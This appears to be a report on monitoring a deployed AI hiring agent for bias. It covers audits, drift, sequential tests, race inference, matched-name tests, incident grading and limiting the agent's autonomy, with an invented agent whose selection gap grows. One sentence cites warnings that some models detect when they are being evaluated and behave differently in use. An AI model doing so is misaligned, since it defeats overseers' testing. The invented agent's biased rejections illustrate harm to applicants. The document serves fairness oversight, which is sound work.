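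| Timing | Once, or at fixed intervals | From launch until the organisation retires the agent |
| Evidence | Test cases or past records | Live decisions, later outcomes where they exist, and traces, which record what the agent read and did in each case |
| Who acts | An auditor, who reports | A named owner, who can restrict or change the agent |
| After a bad result | The organisation can delay the launch while it fixes the system | The organisation limits the agent, finds the people harmed, traces the cause, corrects the system and offers redress |

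The people best placed to notice a problem often cannot see its cause. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares what different auditors can usually examine. Outside researchers can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Trusted third parties may see documentation and run tests under controlled conditions, while internal teams can inspect the model and its training data. An outside auditor might therefore find a ratio of 0.70 but be unable to learn that the agent's memory caused it. The internal team could find the cause, but it may be reluctant to report a fault in its own work. There is also less time after launch, and Vadlamani and colleagues expect deadlines for correcting a live system to rule out full retraining.

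### When the applicants change

An audit result predicts an agent's later decisions only if the agent keeps dealing with the same kinds of people and has the same model, instructions and memory as during the test. Applicants and recruiters must also keep behaving the same way rather than adapting to the agent. All of these can change within months.

Developers sometimes build a fairness rule into a model, but this may not protect it against a changing population. *Is It Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such methods under covariate drift, where the mix of people changes but the link between their features and outcomes does not. Combining the methods with four ordinary learning algorithms produced 22 models with fairness rules. The five datasets covered two university courses, bank fraud, incomes and reoffending. The study trained the models on the first part of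 each dataset and tested them on two later parts.

No model stayed both accurate and fair across all the datasets and measures. In one university course, one model had the largest gap in selection rates in the first two periods and the smallest in the third. An auditor comparing the models on that gap in either of the first two periods would have ranked this model last.

The amount of drift also didn't reliably predict the size or direction of the gap. In the other course, the data for the disadvantaged group, which the researchers defined by citizenship, drifted more than the other group's in both later periods. Yet the difference in error rates went against that group in one period and favoured it in the next. Deho and colleagues found, however, that large, uneven drift in the most influential features tended to come with larger gaps, and that the bank data had little of either. Drift is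 therefore a good reason to measure the gap again, but measuring drift can't replace measuring the gap.

The evidence has limits. The income and reoffending data had no dates, so the researchers altered them to imitate drift. Each university course had fewer than 1,500 records. The models were conventional classifiers, with no memory or tools.

### When the owner changes the model

An employer may also replace the model itself, for instance when a supplier releases a better one. A full audit can take months, so repeating it for every update may be impractical. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out how an auditor could approve a range of updates in advance:

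1. The owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions.
2. The owner describes the set of models it might switch to.
3. The auditor estimates the current gap and looks for models in that set that have nearly the same gap.

They measure the gap for a model f as the absolute difference between two groups' selection rates:

μ(f) = |P(f selects | group 0) − P(f selects | group 1)|

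If μ₀ is the current gap and ε is the tolerance, a model f with gap μ(f) passes when |μ(f) − μ₀| ≤ ε. The invented agent's gap at launch was two percentage points, so with a tolerance of one point, the employer could switch to any model with a gap of one to three points on the same applicants.

The test measures whether the gap has changed, not whether the original gap was acceptable. An auditor who started in month 6, when the gap was nine points, would approve models with gaps of eight to ten points. The formula also ignores the gap's direction, so if the original model favoured group A by two points, a model that favoured group B by two points would pass.

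The number of sampled decisions an audit needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many. For a finite list of candidate models, the number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a long list adds fairly little. For infinite sets, Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension, which reflects how many different patterns of treatment across the two groups the models can produce. An auditor can find a model with a matching gap only if this dimension is finite. Finding every such model is harder, so for large sets Ajarra and Basu estimate what share of the models would pass.

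The method was tested on reoffending and student records, with neural networks and random forests replacing a simple statistical model. With 1,000 sampled decisions, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points for the reoffending data and 0.8 for the student data. The larger error exceeds the invented agent's gap at launch.

The method depends on the owner telling the auditor about planned updates, but an employer that rents a model from a supplier may not know about them. The guarantee also applies only to the population from which the sample was drawn, so it can fail if that population drifts. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work. For agents, approving models in advance would not cover changes in memory.

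### When two futures look the same in the test

Sometimes the information that matters does not exist at the time of the audit. The invented agent would produce the same launch results whether or not recruiters later wrote prejudiced notes about group B. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) analyses this problem for updates to agents. In one example, an agent proposes a new rule for granting access to a system, and the rule passes every test on stored requests. The rule remains safe in one possible future, but in another, different people start using a sensitive route and the rule harms a small group.

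Suppose the audit record is the same in both futures. Whatever method the auditor uses, the chance p of approving the update, the chance q of blocking it and the chance r of declining to decide must then also be the same. Approval is the mistake in the harmful future, and blocking is the mistake in the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, at least one of the two chances of error must be this large:

larger chance of error ≥ (1 − r) ÷ 2

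If an audit would give the same results in two possible futures that call for opposite decisions, an auditor who declines to decide 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of them. More tests help only if their results would differ between the two futures.

Behera and Payal simulated 272 pairs of deployments, each with 50 rounds of updates. The two deployments in each pair had identical audit records but opposite correct decisions. Nine different decision rules, given only the audit records, made the same choices in both deployments of every pair, which was inevitable because the records matched by design. The simulation confirms the argument but does not measure how often such pairs occur in practice. Real audits may contain some useful warning, such as a model readily repeating prejudiced remarks that a tester planted in its memory.

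### Why the audit is still worth doing

An audit before launch can prevent harm altogether. If the invented agent had shown a ratio of 0.70 in testing, the employer could have kept it out of use, and no applicant would have lost a chance because of it. After launch, an employer can at best stop the harm early and try to make up for it.

An audit also allows controlled comparisons. The auditor can test two versions of an agent on the same applications, or test one version on copies of an application that differ only in a sign of group membership. Live data rarely allow this, because each version handles different applicants, and those applicants differ in more than group membership.

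The audit also provides a baseline for investigating later alarms. Without the launch figures, the invented team could not tell in month 6 whether the gap was new or had always been there, and each case needs a different investigation. If the employer keeps the audited version and its test cases, engineers can compare that version with the current one on the same cases. If the old version still gives a ratio of 0.93 but the current one, with its accumulated memory, gives 0.75, something inside the system has probably changed. The engineers would need repeated runs to rule out random variation.

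### Why monitoring cannot replace it

Live data can reveal what an audit misses, but close monitoring can't replace the audit, because monitoring finds harm only after people have been exposed to it. The four-fifths rule first flags the invented agent at the end of month 5. By then, the agent has advanced 520 fewer B applicants than it would have at the launch rate.

Behera and Payal's own monitor gives a sense of the numbers involved. After an update, it records whether each person suffered harm and calculates a harm rate for each group. It then puts a margin of error around each rate. For n outcomes from a group, G groups in total and an overall error allowance of α, the margin is:

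√[ln(2 ÷ αₙ) ÷ 2n], where αₙ = α ÷ [G × n × (n + 1)]

The monitor approves the update if every group's rate plus its margin is no higher than a set threshold. It blocks the update if any group's rate minus its margin is above the threshold. Otherwise it waits for more data.

Suppose there are two groups, an error allowance of 5% and a threshold of 15%, and an update harms 25% of one group. After 400 outcomes from that group, the margin is 14.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 10.7%. Because this is below the threshold, the monitor does not yet block the update, which has already harmed 100 people. If the observed rate stays at 25%, the monitor blocks the update after about 900 outcomes, by which time 225 people in the group have been harmed. The formula is conservative because it allows the monitor to check after every new outcome. Other statistical methods may allow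 an earlier decision, but they also need outcomes.

In the researchers' main simulation, the monitor reached the right answer for all 272 pairs after 20,000 observations. In 18 harder combinations of group size, missing data and distance from the threshold, it met their standard for reliability within 20,000 observations in only four. The smallest groups made up 2% of the people affected, so 20,000 observations would supply only about 400 outcomes from such a group. Hiring is harder still because the monitor has no outcomes for rejected applicants, a problem known as selective labels.

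Monitoring is also immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. Participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from outside government. The paper describes best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology as "nascent". Organisations have trouble detecting drift, keeping logs across many connected systems and recording how people and AI influence each other, and they share little information about incidents. Experts have not settled who should monitor a system, how often, or how much of the work software can do without a person checking it. New monitoring tools are appearing quickly, so some of these gaps may have narrowed since the workshops.

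Rao and colleagues still call testing before launch valuable, but they warn that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently in use. They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Fairness has no category of its own. Vadlamani and colleagues, who adapt the same six categories for audits, place fairness regulations under compliance and discriminatory outcomes under large-scale impacts. An employer that assigns these categories to different teams could easily end up with no team checking the monthly selection rates.

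## Detecting a disparity while the agent is running

Live decisions, the employer's own tests and complaints can each show that a running agent has become biased. Each source has gaps that another can partly fill. In a matched-set test, the employer gives the agent copies of one case that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name.

| Evidence | What it shows best | What it misses |
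|---|---|---|
| Live decisions by group | The effect on real applicants | The cause, and gaps affecting small groups or people whose group nobody recorded |
| Matched-set tests on the live configuration | Whether a sign of group membership changes a decision | Bias through other features, such as career breaks, and changes in who applies |
| Complaints and crowd audits | Problems nobody thought to measure, such as an insulting message | Gaps visible only in totals, and stereotypes that people find believable |

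### A running total of the gap

The four-fifths rule looks at one month at a time, so it ignores a gap that stays moderately large for months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess. For the invented employer, let gap_t be group A's selection rate minus group B's in month t, in percentage points. The running total S starts at zero and changes each month:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + gap_t − 3)

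The alarm sounds when S rises above 4. The 3 is an allowance, halfway between the two-point gap at launch and a four-point gap that the employer would want to catch. A month with a gap below the allowance lowers S, but never below zero, so a long run of such months cannot hide a later problem.

| Month | Gap | Gap − 3 | Running total S | B rate ÷ A rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.93 |
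| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 (alarm) | 0.80 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 0.75 (below four-fifths) |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0.70 |

The alarm sounds in month 4, one month before the ratio first falls below four-fifths. If the team in this invented example had restored the launch rate at once, the agent would have advanced 500 more B applicants in months 5 and 6. But chance could easily move the total by half a point, enough to delay the alarm to month 5.

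The right settings depend on how much the gap normally varies. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a CUSUM chart on artificial patient records for 16 diseases, with three randomly generated cohorts. It introduced a known shift in the error gap between patients with public or no insurance and patients with commercial insurance. With the middle of three alarm limits, the chart caught 40 of 48 shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and gave 27 false alarms. Moving from the lowest limit to the highest cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but raised the number of missed shifts from seven to ten and the number of patients needed to catch the others from about 1,800 to about 3,400.

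With the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A limit that works for one population can therefore fail for another. Roy and colleagues advise choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and setting the limit with data from the population the system serves.

A smaller employer that copied the invented employer's rule would have the same problem. With 10,000 applications a month, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points, so a false alarm would be extremely rare while the true gap stayed at two points. With 1,000 applications a month, the standard error is about 2.9 points, and the same rule would give a false alarm roughly once a year.

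### Why repeated significance tests mislead

An analyst might instead run an ordinary significance test every month and raise the alarm whenever the result falls below the usual 5% level. That level describes the risk of a false alarm from one test. If the agent treats both groups alike, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly tests is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If an agent has no disparity, a year of independent weekly tests at the 5% significance level still has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees for a monitor. A pointwise guarantee means the monitor's estimate is probably right at any one moment, but over an endless run it will almost surely be wrong at some point. Under a uniform guarantee, the estimate is probably right at all moments at once, so an analyst can check it as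 often as they like.

A monitor with a uniform guarantee, such as Behera and Payal's, needs more data to raise an alarm than a monitor without one. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built both kinds in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* and tested them on simulated bank loans and college admissions. Each update took less than a millisecond, so computing time is not a reason to avoid using them.

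One way to get a uniform guarantee is to bet against the claim that the agent is behaving acceptably. Suppose the claim is that the agent advances at least 27% of group B, which is within three points of group A's 30%. The analyst wants to catch a fall to 24%, and starts with a stake of 1:

1. When the agent advances a B applicant, multiply the stake by 0.24 ÷ 0.27, or 0.889.
2. When it rejects one, multiply the stake by 0.76 ÷ 0.73, or 1.041.
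3. Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the claim is true, these bets make no profit on average, so the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks.

A single stake placed in month 1 shrinks while the agent still behaves well and does not reach 20 until month 6. The analyst can avoid this delay by dividing the stake in advance, putting 1/2 on a bet that starts in month 1, 1/6 on month 2, 1/12 on month 3, 1/20 on month 4 and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds. The 1/20 for month 4 grows about 11,600-fold during that month, to about 580, and the alarm sounds that month, as with the CUSUM. This calculation assumes that group A's rate is known and that applicants are independent, whereas a full test would estimate both groups' rates.

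Statisticians call the value of such a stake an e-value. Researchers already use e-values to monitor fairness and calibration, according to *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026). A CUSUM is easier to explain to managers, but it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

Any of these tests should check whether the gap exceeds a tolerance, because with thousands of applicants, a test for any gap at all would probably have flagged the invented agent at launch. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) introduces a test for outside auditors who can only submit cases and see the results. After each case, the test compares how well two explanations fit the results so far, the best one with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap within it. It stops when the evidence clearly favours either explanation or the auditor runs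 out of cases.

When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the test often ended without an answer. Comparing true-positive rates also took more data than comparing selection rates, because only qualified people count toward the true-positive rate. The stopping limits are working values with no exact guarantee. An employer using such a test therefore needs a plan for inconclusive results, such as a larger sample or human review.

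A result of "no significant gap" may also mean only that the group is too small for the test to detect one. In the invented case, one month's data would probably reveal a gap between groups A and B if it were at least about 2.6 points. For a third group with 200 applicants a month, the gap would have to be about nine points. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside each result, so that readers can judge whether the test could have found a gap that matters.

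### Finding out who belongs to which group

To calculate monthly rates by group, the employer must know each applicant's group, and often it does not. The most direct way to find out is to ask applicants, explain that answering is optional and that their answers will not affect the decision, and store the answers where the agent cannot read them.

The job board Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender in September 2021. To study gender bias there, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used about 600,000 earlier self-reports of gender to label the remaining users by first name. The method labels everyone male or female, so it cannot show how the site treats non-binary people.

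A survey can fill some of the gaps, but sending it after decisions are announced can distort the results. Suppose the invented employer sends one after announcing its month-6 decisions, and half of the people it advanced reply, but only a quarter of those it rejected do. Among those who reply, 46.2% of group A and 34.7% of group B would have advanced. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's would appear to be 0.75 when it is really 0.70. Sending the survey before the decisions are made avoids this problem.

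Some applicants may prefer to tell someone other than the employer which group they belong to. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) suggests that insurers use trusted intermediaries, which would hold the group data and measure disparities without showing the insurer who belongs to which group. For hiring, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines whether people would accept a system in which a third party monitors fairness but nobody stores a candidate's full personal data.

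### Inferring race from names and addresses

In the United States, the standard way to infer race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, as *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains. For race R, surname S and neighbourhood G:

P(R | S, G) ∝ P(S | R) × P(R | G)

For example, suppose one in 1,000 people in group B and one in 5,000 in group A have a certain surname, and an applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is 40% B and 60% A. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighbourhood gives 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 for B and 0.0002 × 0.6 = 0.00012 for A. The chance that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.0004 ÷ (0.0004 + 0.00012), or about 77%.

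The formula assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood. It also depends on census tables that list only names held by at least 100 people. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that this leaves out many minority surnames. The latest tables, released in April 2026, cover 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, common first names. About 90% of voters have a surname in the tables.

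Language models may help where no such tables exist. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow (2026) had them generate lists of names typical of each group, and obtained accurate probabilities on US voter files, the 1900 US census and the Lebanese voter registry. But a method that is accurate for the whole population can still make more errors for some people than for others. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) cites evidence that BISG's errors are related to people's social and economic circumstances, which may also affect an agent's decisions.

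Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Under Unawareness* how badly such mistakes can distort a measured gap. In their simplest example, a lender approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and nobody in a low-income one. An analyst who does not know anyone's race assigns each person the majority race of their neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Race a | Race b | Lender's decision | Analyst's label |
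|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 people | 30 people | Approves all | All a |
| Low income | 30 people | 70 people | Rejects all | All b |

The lender approves 70% of race a and 30% of race b, a gap of 40 points, but the analyst finds a gap of 100. In a second example, where the lender favours race b within each neighbourhood, a true gap of 10 points appears to be 46.

The analyst can count a person with a 70% chance of belonging to race a as 0.7 of a member of a and 0.3 of a member of b, rather than assigning each person to one group. This weighting gives the correct 40 points in the first example and about 18 in the second, which is still too large but much closer. Chen and colleagues checked both methods against self-reported race on about 17 million US mortgage applications, and found that assigning people to single groups overstated the gaps while weighting understated them.

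Errors in group labels make a gap look smaller when they are unrelated to the decisions. Suppose that 15% of the invented applicants labelled A really belong to B, and 25% of those labelled B really belong to A. In month 6, the measured rates are 28.65% and 23.25%. Their ratio is 0.81, so the four-fifths rule does not flag the agent, although its true ratio is 0.70. The measured gap is 60% of the true gap every month, so the CUSUM alarm sounds in month 6 instead of month 4.

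If the employer checks the labels against a sample of self-reports, it can correct for errors of this kind:

true gap = measured gap ÷ (0.85 + 0.75 − 1)

In month 6, the corrected figure is 5.4 ÷ 0.6, or 9 points. The correction fails if mislabelled people differ from the rest of their group in ways that affect the decision, as in the lending examples.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a more general correction. It assumes that surnames do not affect outcomes once the analyst accounts for race, address and other recorded facts. A hiring agent that reads surnames could easily break this assumption. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), names and addresses alone generally cannot identify the true gap, so an employer with no self-reports should publish a range of possible gaps instead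 of a single figure.

### Matched-set tests and the noise floor

A matched-set test needs no group data about real applicants, because the tester chooses the names. The tester must still distinguish bias from the noise floor, which is how much the agent's decisions vary when it receives the identical case again.

AgentFairBench, by Morla and colleagues, uses invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile comes in six versions whose names suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and the much smaller open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the prompt, asking a model to decide directly, reason first, simulate a panel discussion or say whether it needed more information. They also tried a longer prompt that did not ask for reasoning.

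An early draft of their own paper contained a mistake that other testers could easily repeat. It compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each name, with the difference between two scores for the same case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the draft took as substantial bias. But six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ and no bias at all:

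- Two scores differ by 1.13σ on average.
- The highest and lowest of six scores differ by 2.53σ on average.
- The ratio is 2.53 ÷ 1.13, or about 2.25.

This mismatch caused almost all of the apparent bias in the draft. The ratio is 1.5 for three groups and 2.73 for ten. The remedy is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six scores for identical cases. Of 40 combinations of model, subject and prompt, 32 exceeded the noise floor under the faulty comparison and ten under the corrected one. Many of those ten involved Llama, which gave almost identical answers each time, so the noise floor was close to zero and the comparison was unreliable.

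The researchers also looked for smaller, consistent differences. For each profile, they shuffled the six scores among the names 10,000 times and checked how often the group averages spread as widely as in the real data. After they allowed for the number of tests, four of the 34 combinations in the main analysis showed a consistent difference, all in hiring: Sonnet and Llama deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable simulating a panel.

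The effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the noise standard deviation. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In all four combinations, profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest, the reverse of what such audits usually look for. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of those profiles and 64.6% of profiles with names suggesting Black women, a ratio of 0.77. No other combination had a ratio below four-fifths.

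Morla and colleagues think the direction of the difference is the finding least likely to replicate. Two other combinations came close to significance, and in one of them names suggesting Black men came lowest. Names can also suggest social class or, for the Hispanic names, foreign birth, so a difference in this test may not be due to race alone. The models showed no group difference in how often they asked for more information, and more elaborate prompts did not steadily increase the spread.

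With 24 hiring profiles and two repeats, the study had a 98% chance of detecting a large shift for one group (0.8 noise standard deviations), but a 66% chance of detecting a moderate one (0.5). The researchers recommend 36 profiles with three repeats, which raises the chance of detecting the moderate shift to 97%. Testing six groups this way takes 648 decisions per prompt. This is cheap for a simple model (1,080 decisions from Haiku cost about $2.20), but an agent that uses tools would cost more.

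AgentFairBench sent each model a single prompt, with no stored memory and no working tools, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent is still fair after running for six months. Morla and colleagues cite a study in which instructions against bias worked in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the prompt included realistic detail. An employer should therefore test a copy of the live agent with its current instructions, memory and retrieved profiles. The copy must not save anything to the real memory or applicant records.

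Even a well-designed test of this kind can miss the hypothetical problem. If the agent has started to penalise career breaks, which are more common in group B, changing the name would not change any decision, even as the gap between the groups in live decisions grew to nine points. The tester could add versions with and without a break, but would first have to suspect that breaks matter.

### Complaints and crowd audits

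Complaints can reveal problems that selection rates don't measure, such as an agent asking some applicants for extra documents. But rejected applicants may not know that an agent made the decision, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the agent is fair.

A crowd audit asks many people to look for or judge possible bias. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (November 2026) examined what such a crowd notices. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations drawn from a US survey of how people spend their time. Of 804 pairings of an activity with a type of group, 506 produced a case where the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, every liberal character completed the census online, compared with 25% of the very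 conservative ones.

The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and asked which case in each pair more deserved a review for bias, collecting 8,010 choices. On pairs shown more than once, participants chose the same case 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Even so, when the researchers combined all the choices, 70 cases stood out as higher or lower priority, compared with about 17 when they shuffled the choices.

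Participants prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases where every character in a group chose the same action. For race and gender, the size of the difference hardly mattered. Participants gave gender cases the lowest priority overall, and some accepted differences because they matched a stereotype. In one case, female characters were more likely to set off a siren when a stranger approached. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits".

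An employer that investigates only widely reported problems could therefore overlook bias that people find normal. It should judge each complaint on its merits, include people from the affected groups among the reviewers, and record disagreements as well as the majority view. Biased behaviour can also reduce the evidence available to support a complaint. In an example from Alexander and colleagues, an agent assumes that a Native American user prefers informal contact, so it phones a clinic instead of booking online, and the user has fewer records to support an appeal.

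The atlas does not measure how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for it and retried situations that showed no difference. The models were also playing characters, whereas a hiring agent judges other people. When two other models were given the same 306 situations, the groups' choices fell in the same order in more than 92% of them, so the pattern is not unique to GPT-5.4.

### Outcomes that arrive late or change because of the decision

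Selection rates are available immediately, but they do not show whether the agent chose well. If the invented employer judges new staff after a year, evidence about the people it hires in month 1 arrives in month 13. The employer never gets this evidence for rejected applicants, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Interview results and recruiters' corrections come sooner, though they may reflect the recruiters' own bias.

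The decision can also change the outcome, as when doctors prevent a complication that a model correctly predicted. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can arrange follow-up appointments for those at high risk. In hiring, an employer might give a mentor to new staff with low scores from the agent. If those staff then do well, the agent may have underrated them, or the mentors may have helped.

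One solution is to assign follow-up partly at random and then weight the results. If high-risk patients had a 10% chance of receiving no follow-up, each one who received none counts ten times, to represent similar patients who did receive it. Where random assignment is unacceptable, analysts can estimate these chances from ordinary records, but they must then assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. An accurate model makes this harder, because doctors may follow its predictions so closely that almost no high-risk patients go without follow-up.

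Feng and colleagues compared several versions of the CUSUM in simulations of 4,000 patients, with a sudden change in risk after the first 500:

| What the chart checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, ignoring the effect of follow-up | Erratic: fastest when risk changed for everyone, among the slowest in some other cases |
| Average accuracy, corrected for follow-up | Slower when the change was small or affected few patients |
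| Accuracy within each chosen group, corrected | Faster or slower than the average, depending on whether the change fell within a chosen group |
| Whether predictions are too extreme for any chosen group | Consistently the most likely to detect the change |

The uncorrected chart sometimes raised an alarm quickly because follow-up had already made the model look worse before the risk changed. The most sensitive chart is harder to interpret, since its alarm may mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because random assignment left fewer patients in that group.

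The simulations cover one medical task, but they suggest that checking groups separately can reveal faults that affect everyone early, as well as unfair ones. The hypothetical employer should use monthly selection rates for the first alarm and job performance as a slower check that accounts for any help employees received because of the agent's scores.

### When to open an incident and how to grade it

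An alarm is useful only if someone must respond to it. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of research on monitoring, describe engineers who set alert rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes. Badly chosen limits then produce so many alerts that people stop paying attention. The invented employer could avoid this by agreeing its rules before launch. Any one of these would open an incident:

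1. The CUSUM rises above 4, or a sequential test finds a gap above three points.
2. A group's selection rate breaches the four-fifths rule, with enough applicants that chance is an unlikely explanation.
3. A matched-set test finds a consistent difference between groups, and a second run with new profiles confirms it.
4. A complaint or a trace shows that the agent treated group membership as a reason for its decision. One confirmed case is enough.
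5. Group labels are missing for so many applicants that the employer can no longer measure the gap.

Some alarms will come from faulty data. Leest and colleagues describe a website where recorded visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a harmless advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a rival's sale that has changed behaviour, or a fault in the data system. The hypothetical team could spend up to one working day looking for errors such as duplicated applications or swapped labels. If it finds none, the incident stays open, even if nobody can yet explain the gap.

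The grade should depend on what a wrong decision costs people, as well as on the size of the gap. These limits are one workable choice for the invented employer:

| Grade | Conditions | Time to decide what the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The ratio is 0.90 or higher, and staff can reverse the decisions before anyone loses an opportunity | Two weeks |
| Serious | The ratio is at least 0.80 but below 0.90, or people may already have lost opportunities | Two working days |
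| Critical | The ratio is below 0.80, or the agent used group membership as a reason to reject someone | One hour |

If an incident meets the conditions for two grades, the higher one applies. When the evidence is uncertain, the team grades the incident by the largest gap that is plausible given the data, and lowers the grade if better evidence shows a smaller gap. An agent that decides on medical care or detention would need stricter limits, because even a small gap could do severe harm.

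Under these rules, the alarm in month 4 opens a serious incident because the ratio is exactly 0.80. The owner has two working days to decide whether the agent may keep rejecting people on its own. If nobody acts, the incident becomes critical when the month-5 figures arrive.

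## Containing the harm by reducing the agent's autonomy

When an incident opens, the agent's owner has to decide what the agent may still do before anyone knows why the gap has grown. Owners usually lower the agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do without a person's decision. This limits the harm only if the people who take over decide differently from the agent, and experiments suggest they may not always do so.

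### A ladder of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to the invented hiring agent, whose users are recruiters.

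| Level | Recruiter's role | What the hiring agent does | What moving down to this level stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Observer | Decides every application, while recruiters can only read its logs or switch it off | (Highest level) |
| 4 | Approver | Decides, but needs approval for certain actions, such as rejections | Rejections that nobody has approved |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the screening, but asks recruiters what to look for and revises its work on their advice | Screening criteria that the agent adopts without asking |
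| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the applications with recruiters, who can edit its work or take over any case | Agent decisions in the cases recruiters keep |
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, for example by summarising a CV | All decisions by the agent |

Until the alarm, the invented agent works between levels 4 and 5, because recruiters review only some of its results.

Reducing the agent's autonomy changes who decides, but the recruiter may still rely on biased material. Even at level 1, a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job can lead to a rejection. Applicants have no role at any level, so they depend on the recruiter to notice such errors.

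Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An employer can reduce either, and Singapore's framework for agents includes access limits and human approvals. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A rejection email is just as hard to take back when a recruiter has approved it. The employer could instead replace the agent's "reject" tool with one that marks an application "on hold". Applicants would wait longer, but the employer could correct mistakes before telling them the result.

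### Six ways to limit the agent

The speeds in this table assume that the invented employer prepared each option before launch.

| Choice | Speed | Cost | Who waits | New bias it may bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Minutes | Recruiters read all 10,000 applications a month | All applicants and hiring managers | The recruiters' own bias, which the employer may never have measured |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours | Low, but later improvements are lost | Almost nobody | Errors on kinds of applicants the old version rarely met |
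| No rejection without a person | Under an hour | 736 hours of reading a month | People the agent would reject | Longer waits for group B, and approval of biased proposals |
| Frozen memory and retraining | Minutes | Very low | Nobody | None at first, but the present gap remains and the agent cannot adjust to change |
| Removal of one tool or task | Minutes to hours | Depends on the tool | Applicants whose cases need that tool | Heavier reliance on the information that remains |
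| Simple fallback rule | Hours | Low, but more unsuitable people may reach interview | Almost nobody | A requirement that fewer members of one group meet |

A full stop, a freeze, an approval requirement or the removal of a tool could meet Microsoft's 60-minute limit for a first containment action.

Freezing the agent's memory stops its own decisions from making the bias worse but doesn't reduce the existing bias, so a freeze needs to be combined with another measure.

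Restoring an earlier version helps if the fault developed inside the agent, but engineers must restore the old memory and retrieved profiles as well as the old model. If more B applicants now have career breaks, and the agent has always penalised breaks, the launch version could produce the same 21% selection rate. Engineers can check this by running the launch version on the month-6 applications without acting on the results.

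If a person must approve each rejection, the delay can create a new disadvantage. In month 6 the agent proposes to reject 79% of group B and 70% of group A. If the people it advances go straight to interview, a larger share of group B has to wait, and managers may fill the posts before reviewers reach those applications. The employer can avoid this by releasing all the results for a vacancy together.

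Reviewing only group B's rejections would cut the work from 736 hours to 316. But it would treat applicants differently because of their group, which could itself be unlawful, and would miss wrongful rejections in group A.

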